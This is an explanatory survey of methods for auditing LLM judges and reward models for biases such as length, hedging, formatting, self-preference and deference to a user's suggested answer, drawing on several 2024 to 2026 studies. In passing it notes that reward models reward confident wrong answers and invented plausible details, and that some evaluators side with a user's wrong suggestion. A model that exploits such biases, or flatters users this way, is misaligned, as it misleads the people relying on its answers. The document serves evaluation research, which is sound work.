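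The method's weak point is how it defines equal quality. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average when rating the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. Three experts who grouped similar answers agreed with the method on 79.8% of pairs, though Yang and colleagues had deliberately chosen close cases. If a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer both score 8.5, the strong model's answer is more likely to have been underrated, so a strong judge that picks its own answer may be right. Noisy scores could therefore exaggerate self-preference in strong models unless the baseline fully accounts for this effect.

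A judge can favour its own answers without recognising them as its own. *Play Favorites* cites a finding that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model can easily predict. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model. *Beyond the Surface* found that response style and a judge's post-training data both affect self-preference. Hiding which model wrote each response would therefore not be enough to remove self-preference.

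## Changing one feature of a response and rescoring it

A one-feature edit tests whether a feature such as length causes an evaluator's errors. The auditor rewrites a response so that it differs in one feature and is otherwise as good as before, then has the evaluator score it again:

1. Choose a feature that shouldn't affect the verdict under the standard, or one whose proper effect is known.
2. Edit the response to add, remove or change the feature.
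3. Confirm that the edit left the quality alone, using people or, for checkable answers, a program.
4. Rescore the edited response with the same prompt, settings and display order.
5. Count the verdicts that moved towards the edited response and those that moved away from it.

Suppose an auditor adds harmless filler to one answer in each of 200 pairs, and 44 verdicts change. Some of them would have changed if the judge had seen the unedited pairs again, so the 44 changes mix noise and bias. Noise moves verdicts in both directions equally often on average. If 34 verdicts moved towards the padded answer and 10 moved away, McNemar's test gives $(34-10)^2/44$, or about 13.1, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about three times in 10,000. A split of 22 and 22 would give zero and no sign of bias, even though the same number of verdicts changed.

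Padding raised the padded answers' win rate by (34 − 10)/200, or 12 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 18. Only changed verdicts show the direction of a bias, so detecting a small bias takes a large sample. To detect a 60:40 split with 80% power, an auditor needs about 194 changed verdicts, which takes about 880 pairs if 22% of verdicts change, as here.

The auditor should pick at random which answer to edit. If the auditor always edits the weaker answer, an edit that only adds a little random noise to the scores will switch more verdicts towards that answer than away from it, because most verdicts favored the stronger answer before the edit.

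A reward model gives nearly the same score each time it rates the same response, but incidental wording in the edit can still change the score, so the direction of the changes matters for reward models too. The auditor can also use the size of each change, which gives more information than a count of reversed verdicts.

### Length and hedging in five reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models. Four are recent and rank near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. The fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

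Fein and colleagues tested the effect of length on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempted each problem 100 times, and from these attempts they sampled one correct solution (171 words on average) and one incorrect solution (184 words). The same model then rewrote the correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words, while keeping the answer. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution outscored the incorrect one. If length had no effect, accuracy would be the same for the short and long versions.

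| Reward model | Accuracy, short correct answer | Accuracy, long correct answer | Change (points) | Correlation of reward with length, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 | 0.27 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 | 0.30 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 | 0.37 |

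DeBERTa couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for length rather than skill at mathematics. Someone who tested only long correct answers would have ranked it first. The four newer models have the opposite bias, because their developers curated the training data to remove the preference for length. Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

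The experiment lengthened only the correct solution, so something other than length could explain the newer models' results. The small model that wrote the long versions might have introduced mistakes, or the rewriting might have made the scores more random and pulled accuracy towards 50%. Lengthening the incorrect solution as well would help to distinguish these explanations. A model's accuracy should then rise if it penalizes length, but fall if the rewriting makes its scores more random. Some evidence points to length. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction in each model's internal activations that separates long solutions from short ones, three of the four newer models recovered about three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

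To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before an answer. An unbiased evaluator needn't ignore this edit, because a direct correct answer is more useful than a hedged one. Fein and colleagues instead specify the order that the rewards $r$ should follow:

$$r(C) \ge r(C{+}U) \ge r(I{+}U) \ge r(I)$$

Here $C$ is a correct answer, $I$ is an incorrect one, and $U$ is the expression of uncertainty. Hedging may lower a correct answer's score, but that answer should still score higher than an incorrect one. Hedging should raise an incorrect answer's score.

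On four sets of mathematics, reasoning and knowledge questions, hedging the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, scored a hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one on only 26.5% of the multiple-choice mathematics problems. Random scoring would give about 50%, so noise can't explain this result.

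Hedging usually lowered the scores of wrong answers too. On the same problems, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher 0.7% of the time. The exception was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the PlausibleQA question set, where it scored the hedged wrong answer higher 62.6% of the time. In the other cases, a language model trained against these reward models would get more reward for sounding certain, even when it was wrong.

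Edits to the prompt work in the same way. For example, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice prompts among positions A to D. The standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions ranged from 0.8 points for Skywork-Llama-8B on MMLU to 27.7 points for DeBERTa on mathematics.

They also added a user's suggested answer, either correct or wrong, to questions each model otherwise got right. When the suggestion was wrong, the models chose it 24% to 63% of the time. The correct suggestions serve as a control. AllenAI-Llama-8B chose the right answer 99.6% of the time when the user suggested it and a wrong suggestion 58% of the time, which is a clear tendency to agree with the user. DeBERTa chose the right answer only 60% of the time when the user suggested it, so part of its 63% rate of choosing wrong suggestions is probably a reaction to any added text.

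### Why a correlation with length can mislead

In other work from 2026, Norman and colleagues reported near-zero length correlations for preference judges, below 0.011 for all 21, according to *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't contradict Fein and colleagues, who tested different evaluators. Reward models can learn a preference for length from their training pairs, or lose it when developers filter those pairs, whereas preference judges aren't trained on such pairs.

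The two studies also measured different things, because a correlation with length doesn't separate the effect of length from that of quality. Suppose quality and length both have a standard deviation of one and a correlation of 0.5, so longer answers tend to be better. If a judge's score is quality minus half of length, its covariance with length is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, so the scores don't correlate with length. But padding an answer by one standard deviation lowers its score by half a point. The scores of a judge that tracked quality perfectly would have a correlation of 0.5 with length, so the judge would look biased.

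The last column of the table shows this in real models. On RewardBench 2, all five reward models gave higher rewards to longer responses, including the four that penalised length in the editing test. A team that relied on the correlations might have added a length penalty to models that already penalised length. The two tests used different material, so the models might also treat length differently in mathematics than elsewhere.

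In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, lengthening answers with a fixed string produced a measurable bias even in the stronger preference judges. But adding an irrelevant string is a cruder edit than giving a fuller explanation, and an evaluator could reasonably respond to the two differently.

A correlation also depends on the set of responses. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that use only the surface form of two responses. Across five public label sets, these predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench. RewardBench's builders tried to control for length by requiring that the chosen response be no longer than the rejected one, so the shorter response is correct in 59.7% of pairs. An accurate judge will therefore seem to prefer shorter responses on RewardBench, and may seem to prefer longer ones on a set where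 the better answers are longer.

Some features can't be conveniently edited, such as the writing style of a particular language model. Fein and colleagues tested whether reward models favour such styles. They measured how predictable each response was to one language model compared with a panel of others, then correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value and reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Like the length correlations, these correlations don't prove bias, because text typical of one model may simply be better.

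### CALM, RM-Bench and JudgeBiasBench

Teams can use several public test sets instead of writing their own edits. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced CALM, which tests preference judges for 12 biases. *RM-Bench* (2024) tests reward models on style differences and subtle content errors. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced JudgeBiasBench, which tests both preference judges and reward models for 12 biases.

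| Test set | What the builders edit | How they establish quality | What they measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALM | Answers (length, emotional tone, fake citations, broken logic) and the judge's instructions (invented majority opinions, the writer's identity, irrelevant remarks) | Five people reviewed the length, tone and logic edits | Share of verdicts that survive the edit, against the share that survive a plain repeat |
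| RM-Bench | Style, and a subtle flaw in one answer | The builders know which answer contains the flaw | Accuracy |
| JudgeBiasBench | Pairs from a human-labelled dataset, 500 for each bias | A strong model discards pairs in which the edit reversed the true preference | Errors on pairs that the evaluator originally got right |

CALM measures noise by having the judge repeat the same comparisons without the edit. In the hypothetical padding test, 156 of 200 verdicts stayed the same after padding, a robustness rate of 78%. If 78% also stayed the same on the repeat, padding changed no more verdicts than noise did. However, the difference between the two rates doesn't show the direction of the bias, so a judge that favours length and one that penalises it can get the same score.

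CALM's length test is also one-sided, because Ye and colleagues lengthened only the worse answer in each pair. A judge biased against length would mostly reject that answer again, so the test could miss that bias. In their tone test, 97% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's verdicts stayed the same when they rewrote the worse answer in an angry tone, but only 26% did when they rewrote the better answer that way. The judge strongly disfavoured angry answers, but it would have looked almost perfectly robust if they had edited only the worse ones.

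*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes a formatting test with a similar limit. Llama-3.3-70B adds equations, step headings and labels to incorrect mathematics answers and rewrites the correct answers as plain text. This makes a bias toward formatting easy to detect. But every edit favours the incorrect answer, so a judge that penalised formatting would get an excellent score.

JudgeBiasBench counts only pairs that the evaluator got right before the edit. Zhou and colleagues do this to separate judgement bias, in which an irrelevant feature changes the verdict, from judgement error, in which the evaluator lacks the knowledge or reasoning to see which answer is better. A judge that accepts "the square root of 36 is 7" has made an error, even if it has no preference for any style.

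This condition can make a noisy judge look biased. Suppose a judge always gets 60 of 100 pairs right and flips a coin on the other 40. It gets about 80 right, 20 of them by luck. If it judges those 80 pairs again, unedited, it will get about 10 wrong, a 12.5% error rate that could be mistaken for bias. Rescoring unedited pairs, as CALM does, would show how much of the effect is noise.

The quality check in JudgeBiasBench also depends on a model. If that model is biased toward long answers, it may discard the pairs in which padding is most persuasive, and the remaining pairs would understate the bias.

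Ye and colleagues tested models from 2024, so CALM's published scores are mainly of historical interest. Those judges kept 88% to 98% of their verdicts after an answer was lengthened, compared with 97% to nearly 100% when they judged the same answers again. Liu and colleagues published more recent scores for the other two sets in September 2026. RM-Bench-Hard is the part of RM-Bench in which the wrong answer has the more appealing style.

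| Reward model | RM-Bench-Hard | JudgeBiasBench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 73.9% |
| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 57.8% |
| GRM-8B | 50.9% | 70.1% |
| GRM-3B | 48.9% | 70.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Mean | 52.5% | 67.0% |

Guessing would score 50%. The 2024 paper on RM-Bench found that the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance when style interfered. The five models here average only slightly above chance. None of them has more than eight billion parameters, so the table doesn't show how larger evaluators perform.

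The two sets also rank the models differently. InternLM2-7B is second on RM-Bench-Hard and last on JudgeBiasBench, so a good score on one doesn't show that a model resists bias in general. Liu and colleagues report accuracy on all pairs in both sets, not only those the model judged correctly before the edit. A low score may therefore reflect weak judgement as well as bias, so a team should also score the unedited pairs.

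### When an edit changes more than one thing

The main objection to this approach is that an edit seldom changes only one feature. A longer answer may contain new facts or new mistakes, and a language model asked to change the tone may also fix the spelling. The score may then change because of one of these unintended differences.

Sometimes the edit also changes the response's quality. In one of CALM's examples, Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred a clear, correct answer, then rejected an angry version of it, explaining that the confrontational tone might put users off. Rejecting the angry version is an error if the judge is supposed to assess only correctness, but not if it is supposed to assess what a user would want to read.

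Human review catches some of these problems. For CALM, five students with relevant expertise examined the edits and decided by majority vote. They judged that every lengthened answer was indeed longer and that 92.8% were free of other biases. The remaining 7.2% can still matter, since it would be about 14 of the 200 edits in the invented test. If all 14 had moved verdicts towards the padded answer for some other reason, the split would be 20 to 10 instead of 34 to 10, and McNemar's statistic would fall to 3.3, below the usual threshold of 3.84. Auditors should therefore discard faulty edits before rescoring. They can also show reviewers the original and edited versions without saying which is which. If the edit did not change quality, reviewers should prefer each version about equally often.

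Editing a feature in both directions helps separate its effect from the side effects of rewriting. Suppose lengthening answers raises a reward model's score by 0.5 on average, and shortening other answers raises it by 0.1. If the side effects are the same in both directions, and added length raises the score as much as lost length lowers it, then rewriting itself adds 0.3, lengthening adds another 0.2, and shortening subtracts 0.2. Liu and colleagues build on this idea when they train a model to recognise features inside a reward model. They use both lengthening and shortening rewrites, with a separate term to account for the changes that all rewrites share.

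Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, compare two rewritten versions instead of an original and a rewrite. They rewrite each response to change the feature, then rewrite the result to change it back. Let $R(y)$ be the reward for response $y$, and let $\text{Re}(y, w)$ be a rewrite that gives the response the feature ($w=1$) or removes it ($w=0$). For a response that starts with the feature, the estimated effect is

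$$R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

For a response that starts without it, the estimate is

$$R\big(\text{Re}(y,1)\big) - R\big(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,1),0)\big)$$

Suppose being long adds 0.5 to a response's reward, and the first rewrite also polishes the prose, which adds 0.4. The second rewrite doesn't polish the prose further because it is already polished.

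| Original | Its reward | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Estimate from one rewrite | RATE estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.0 | 1.9 (long) | 1.4 (short) | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Long | 1.5 | 1.4 (short) | 1.9 (long) | 0.1 | 0.5 |

A single rewrite overstates the effect for short originals and understates it for long ones. These errors cancel when there are equal numbers of each, but if 80% of the originals are short, the single-rewrite average is 0.74, while RATE still gives 0.5.

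Reber and colleagues show that rewriting a response to change one feature can change others too. They changed the sentiment of responses from the HH-RLHF dataset and then changed it back. The rewards from ArmoRM, a reward model, did not return to their original distribution, though they should have if the rewriter had altered only the sentiment.

RATE is provably unbiased if the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction and if they add to the reward separately, so that polishing changes the reward by the same amount in a long response as in a short one. Correcting typos while changing the sentiment plausibly meets both conditions. Length is harder because lengthening tends to add explanations and sometimes mistakes, while shortening tends to cut caveats. These side effects differ by direction, so RATE won't remove them, and an auditor who uses it for length still needs someone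 to check the content of the rewrites.

Fein and colleagues compared original solutions with single rewrites. An auditor could extend their test by having the same model shorten each long rewrite, then comparing the long and short versions. This would remove any general effect of rewriting from the comparison, but mistakes that appear only in the long version could still affect the scores.

### Edits that should change the verdict

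A judge that always gives the same verdict would pass every test in which the right result is no change. Chen and colleagues therefore measure two rates. Invariance, $S$, is the share of harmless edits after which the verdict stays the same. Sensitivity, $R$, is the share of meaningful edits after which it changes:

$$S = P(\text{same verdict} \mid \text{harmless edit}), \qquad R = P(\text{different verdict} \mid \text{meaningful edit})$$

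The judge that always gives the same verdict has $S=1$ and $R=0$, while one that changed its verdict after every edit would have $S=0$ and $R=1$. Both judges are useless, but averaging the two rates would give each a score of 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report the rates separately.

An August 2026 study tested seven judges on whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits changed only the wording or register. Others made the claim cover more cases, for example by replacing "this basin" with "all basins", or made it more emphatic, for example by turning "may improve" into "substantially and consistently improves". Human annotators decided which edits should change the verdict, and their agreement had to be at least 0.75. Models from three separate families wrote the edits, checked them and judged the results, so no family judged its own edits.

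A judge can raise its sensitivity by changing its verdict more readily, but this lowers its invariance. To compare judges fairly, Chen and colleagues asked each for a graded score, applied their own cut-off to turn the scores into verdicts, and compared the judges at an invariance of at least 0.90. At that level, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of meaningful ones.

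All seven judges responded more often to edits that made a claim cover more cases than to edits that made it more emphatic, by an average of 12.1 percentage points. A team that uses such a judge to reward careful scientific writing could therefore get overconfident claims even if the judge passes its tests for length and formatting.

The 31.9% figure depends partly on how the test turns scores into verdicts. If a judge gives a lower score after an edit but the score doesn't cross the cut-off, the test counts the edit as missed. Comparing the graded scores before and after the edit would show whether the score stayed the same or changed only slightly. The result also covers only one quality, and a judge that misses emphatic wording may do well where emphasis doesn't matter.

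RM-Bench had already tested reward models on subtle errors in 2024, and one of CALM's tests has a model wreck the logic of the better answer, so Chen and colleagues go too far in saying that, to their knowledge, earlier evaluations of judges never measured sensitivity. In the CALM test, Ye and colleagues counted a changed verdict as correct and reported rates of 92% to 98%. Judges seem to detect severe damage far more reliably than a small change of meaning, so an auditor should make the edits that change meaning about as subtle as the differences the judge will face in use.

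## Searching for biases that nobody has listed

Editing tests only find biases that somebody thought to test. Few people would think to test the effect of extra spaces between words, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) found in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B often scores a response higher when three spaces separate its words instead of one.

A checklist can also miss a bias it names if the bias appears only on some prompts. On a broad mix of 512 prompts, the same reward model favoured only one of seven formatting features, bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists.

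Most searches for unlisted biases follow the same steps:

1. Collect surprising verdicts, such as those that contradict reference labels or a stronger judge.
2. Have a person or a language model propose features that would explain them.
3. Add each feature to fresh responses, or remove it, and rescore them.
4. Keep the features that still change the verdict on data that played no part in the search.

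UNMASK and Movva and colleagues' method look for patterns in a dataset's labels. The third step here tests the evaluator itself, because it may not have learned those patterns.

### From a typing error to triple spaces

Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics, such as medical advice and conspiracy theories, and had a language model generate prompts for each. Six other models answered the prompts. A language model then read the answers with their scores and proposed features that were more common in the high-scoring ones. Wang and colleagues didn't tell this model they were looking for biases, because it might have repeated well-known ones.

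To test a feature $A$, a model adds it to existing responses and changes as little else as possible. If $y_1$ is a response with the feature and $y_0$ the same response without it, the two measurements are

$$R(A) = E[r(y_1) - r(y_0)], \qquad J(A) = P(\text{judge prefers } y_1 \text{ to } y_0)$$

where $r$ is the reward and the judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The feature counts as a bias if $R(A)$ is above zero and $J(A)$ is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model likes it and the judge doesn't. In each round, the search keeps the candidates that best meet both conditions and asks a language model for variations on them.

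The triple-space bias took four steps to emerge:

| Candidate feature | Average change in reward | Judge prefers the edited version |
|---|---|---|
| Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
| Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The search took this direction because one sampled response happened to contain a typing error. The reward model penalized typing errors, and only the later variations turned up something it rewarded. Refining candidates seems to help in general. Wang and colleagues compared two searches with 320 candidates each, and the one that varied its best candidates over four rounds found more biases than the one that proposed all 320 before testing any. However, they ran each version only once.

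The description of a candidate bias can be narrower than the underlying bias. On questions about made-up events, the search found a candidate bias toward responses that include a brief, unsourced quotation from an official. Wang and colleagues then tested a broader feature, false but plausible details about the event. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the version with them only 16% of the time.

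This search uses Claude's judgement in place of human judgement, so it finds disagreements between Claude and the reward model. It can't find a bias that both models share, and Claude's own errors may look like biases in the reward model. Wang and colleagues therefore read the final candidate biases themselves and removed those that people wouldn't object to.

### BiasScope

Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, search for biases in preference judges. They begin with a library of seven known biases and use a stronger model, Qwen2.5-72B, as a "teacher":

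1. The teacher rewrites the worse answer in each RewardBench pair so that it shows a bias drawn at random from the library.
2. The judge compares the altered pairs and explains its verdicts.
3. Where the judge is wrong, it explains its reasoning further, and the teacher reads the explanation and names a bias that could account for the error.
4. The teacher merges similar candidates and drops those already in the library.
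5. The teacher rewrites the wrong answers in JudgeBench to show each remaining candidate. If the judge's error rate rises, the candidate joins the library and the process repeats, for up to four rounds.

A judge's explanation may not be the real reason for its verdict, so the fifth step matters most. The table shows four of the seven judges.

| Judge | JudgeBench error rate | Average error rate with a kept bias added | Biases kept |
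|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.6% | 53.1% | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.4% | 48.1% | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.7% | 52.5% | 29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7% | 47.8% | 19 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger judges have fewer detectable biases, but the number found also depends on how BiasScope selects biases and how much data it searches. BiasScope keeps a candidate after any rise in the error rate. Rewriting an answer changes some verdicts by chance, so an irrelevant feature has almost an even chance of being kept. A weaker judge also makes more errors, which give the teacher more opportunities to propose candidates. Of the seven judges, Qwen2.5-1.5B had the most kept biases but the smallest average rise in error rate. In one experiment with Mistral-7B, a single round found 12 biases on a quarter of RM-Bench and 27 on the whole set.

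Chance alone probably doesn't explain the rises in error rate. If rewriting randomly changed 150 of about 620 verdicts, the error rate would typically move up or down by about two percentage points. The rises alone would average about 1.6 points, well below the 4.5 to 10.8 points that Lai and colleagues report.

Length may explain much of the effect, however. In a separate test on RewardBench, the altered answers were about 30% longer than the originals and raised the error rates of two judges by an average of 21 points. After Lai and colleagues cut the answers to roughly their original length, the increase was 2.2 points. Cutting an answer short can also make it less convincing, so 2.2 points may understate the effect of the bias. When answers that the teacher had only lengthened were cut in the same way, the judges' error rate was 2.5 points below the original, about five points lower than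 with the biased answers. A better control would have the teacher rewrite answers to a similar length without adding bias.

Lai and colleagues also used ten of the biases found in Qwen2.5-1.5B to build a harder test set, JudgeBench-Pro. They made ten altered versions of each of JudgeBench's 620 pairs, 6,200 in total, and kept the 1,341 that Qwen3-32B judged wrongly whichever answer was shown first. Human reviewers removed 163 pairs whose answers reached the same result, leaving 1,178.

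The paper's introduction gives 25.9% as the rise in the average error rate from JudgeBench to JudgeBench-Pro, presumably in percentage points. A later section gives it as the average error rate on JudgeBench-Pro, which can't be right. The five judges' error rates on that set ranged from 20.4% to 74.7%, so their average can't be below $(74.7 + 4 \times 20.4)/5$, or 31.3%. The introduction also reports that four of the five did no better than guessing, which puts the average at about 49% or higher.

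That rise combines the effect of the biases with the effect of how the pairs were selected. Qwen3-32B's errors determined which pairs stayed in the set, and some of those pairs were probably hard before anyone altered them. Scoring the same judges on the unaltered versions of the 1,178 pairs would separate the two effects.

### RewardExplainer's counterfactual filter

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to explain a reward model's choices. Given two responses and which one scored higher, the explainer proposes short descriptions of what may have raised the score, such as "restates the original equation before solving it".

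A counterfactual filter then tests each proposal. Another language model adds the feature to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removes the feature from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its score. A proposal passes only if both scores change as expected. He and colleagues also train the explainer by rewarding it for proposals that pass.

The filter ignores the size of the change in score. If each edit moved the score up or down at random, a quarter of proposals would pass both tests. Across three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed, compared with 19% to 23% for an older method that chooses from a fixed list of attributes. The explainer does find features that affect the score, but passing the filter is weak evidence that any particular feature does.

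A feature can pass both tests without being a bias. In one example, the prompt asks why cattle can fly, and the lower-scoring response muddles the answer by implying that cattle have wings. The proposed feature is answering the question directly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" raised the score from 0.30 to 3.03, but it also added a correct statement, which a good reward model should favour.

When looking for biases, He and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that the reward model must have disagreed with the human label on the pair. They applied both conditions to 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral-7B, and GPT-5.5 grouped the surviving proposals into six mechanisms:

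- padding an answer with text that adds little
- using polished or technical language
- repeating the user's own details back to them
- adding related uses or topics that nobody asked about
- sounding more decisive than the content warrants
- adding precise-looking uncertainty ranges

Fifty pairs is a small sample, and the second condition makes it smaller. If the reward model agreed with people on 80% of pairs, only ten would remain. The human label could also be wrong, or the disagreement could be about something other than the proposed feature. Uncertainty ranges, for instance, improve an answer when they are accurate.

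He and colleagues provide indirect support for the six mechanisms. They added the mechanisms to rejected responses and retrained RM-Mistral-7B on the resulting pairs. Its score on JudgeBiasBench rose from 69.0% to 74.5%, compared with 70.1% after retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data. This suggests that the mechanisms were useful as a group, but it doesn't show which of them were real biases. Testing each one on new pairs would show that.

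### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A search that relies on proposed biases can miss any that the proposer doesn't think of. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoid this problem by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word or word fragment that a language model handles as one unit. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Gemma models about 256,000.

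For one small Gemma-based reward model, the highest-scoring tokens included "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity" and "wonder". The lowest-scoring tokens included slurs and words for violent crimes, but also "pathologist" and "blacks" (both −9.25), which scored almost the same as "killers" (−9.31).

Christian and colleagues then used an optimisation method to search for longer high- and low-scoring answers. They again found that reward models devalued references to certain groups, including "Black people", "Jews" and "homosexuals". They suggest that training reward models to avoid harm may have caused this. Such training penalises hateful text, which often names these groups, so a reward model could learn to penalise the names themselves.

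They also found that reward models overvalue common words and that models with similar training, even from the same developer, can rank tokens very differently. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), a follow-up that also uses exhaustive token search, links some of these differences to the language model each reward model was built on. It found that reward models built on Llama consistently preferred words associated with agency, while those built on Gemma had a different preference.

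Exhaustive scoring only covers short answers, because the number of possible answers multiplies with each added token. The results also depend on the prompt. With the "greatest thing" prompt, the models separated positive words more finely than negative ones, and a negative prompt reversed this. A strange score for a single word is therefore a reason to investigate further. An auditor could swap group names in ordinary responses and check whether the scores change.

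### Searching a model's activations

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of reward models' preference for Markdown in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while processing text. They created 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one with Markdown and one without. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into separate features and selected the ten that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown. Setting these features to zero raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench by an average of 7.3 points across six reward models.

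Sun and colleagues found most of the features they associated with Markdown in layers 1 to 3 of the network. But they searched only the first ten layers, because their autoencoders reproduced later activations poorly, so the result doesn't rule out a role for later layers.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) similarly studied seven biases in preference judges, such as deference to authority and to majority opinion. For each bias, they found a direction in which the biased input shifted the judge's activations. Pushing the activations in that direction made the judge score unaltered answers as if they contained the biasing feature, and pushing them the opposite way restored fairer scores. Random pushes of the same size had about a tenth of the effect.

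These directions also helped predict which altered answers would lose points. On three benchmarks that Xu and colleagues hadn't used for training, a predictor that used the directions reached an AUC of 0.82, compared with about 0.63 for one that used only the text. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher risk of losing points to a randomly chosen answer that lost points than to one that didn't, and guessing gives 0.5. The kinds of bias in these benchmarks were also in the predictor's training data.

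Both methods start with a bias that someone has already named, so they explain and control known biases rather than find new ones. Wang and colleagues tried using sparse autoencoders to find undesirable features that raise the reward. Their early attempts were less successful than having a language model propose features, though they still consider sparse autoencoders a viable approach.

### False discoveries

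A search that tests enough features will find biases that don't exist. If an auditor tests 40 features that have no effect on the judge at the 5% significance level, two will look like biases on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{40}$, or 87%.

Held-out confirmation removes most of these false positives. The auditor sets some prompts aside before the search begins, then uses them to retest only the features that passed the first test. Of the 40 irrelevant features, an average of $40 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.1$ would pass both tests. The split should be by prompt, because responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

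Fresh data also gives a better estimate of a bias's size. Suppose a feature's true effect is to raise the reward by 0.1, and the estimate has a standard error of 0.1. A positive estimate is significant only if it is at least 0.196, so every significant positive estimate is at least about twice the true effect. Repeating the measurement on held-out prompts removes this exaggeration.

The auditor can also use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 tests and an overall level of 5%, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00125. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real biases.

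Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict. This rate is the average share of false findings among everything the search reports. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

It then reports the first $k$ features. Here $q$ is the highest false discovery rate the auditor will accept. The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways.

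Suppose 40 tests give p-values of 0.0004, 0.0011, 0.003, 0.0045, 0.006, 0.021, 0.034 and 0.048, and the other 32 are all above 0.05. Without a correction, the auditor would report eight biases. Bonferroni keeps two. Benjamini-Hochberg, which controls the false discovery rate, keeps five at $q = 0.05$, because the fifth-smallest p-value is below $5 \times 0.05/40 = 0.00625$ and no larger one meets its own limit. Controlling the false discovery rate is usually better for a first search whose findings will be retested, since a bias missed at this stage won't be tested again.

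The correction must count every feature tested on the data, including those the auditor discarded. Wang and colleagues didn't have to count all 320 candidates because they tested the finalists on new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of finalists. After they removed duplicates and harmless features by hand, 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics remained. They tested these on a third set of prompts at the 1% level, and ten were significant for both the reward model and the judge. If none of the 17 were real biases, we would expect fewer than one to pass.

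Rewriting a response can have side effects, such as more polished prose. These recur on held-out prompts, so neither fresh data nor a correction removes them. Wang and colleagues reduced the risk from these side effects by using rewriting models from three companies. An auditor can also include rewrites that add no feature and require a candidate bias to outperform them.

### Planting a known bias

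If a search finds nothing, the evaluator may be sound or the search may be weak. To tell which, an auditor can train a known bias into an evaluator and check whether the search finds it. For example, the auditor could relabel some preference pairs so that the answer ending with a question always wins, then train one reward model on the altered labels and another on the originals. To confirm that the first model learned the bias, the auditor would change only whether an answer ends with a question and check that the score changes as expected. Someone who doesn't know which model is which then runs the search on both.

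The detection rate is the share of planted biases that the search finds, and the unaltered models show how often it raises a false alarm. Precise estimates require many planted biases. For example, finding 14 of 20 gives a detection rate of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85%. The biases should vary in strength and in how often the feature they concern appears in responses. If a feature occurs in 1% of responses and the search covers 100 responses, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains the feature.

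No published study appears to have trained known biases into reward models or preference judges and reported how often a complete search found them. Wang and colleagues come closest, but they altered a reward model's scores instead of retraining it. They chose three features: opening with a word like "Sure", section headers, and lists. When a response had the feature being tested, they raised its score in one copy of the data and lowered it in the other, then added random noise to both. They tested only whether the first step of their search proposed that feature.

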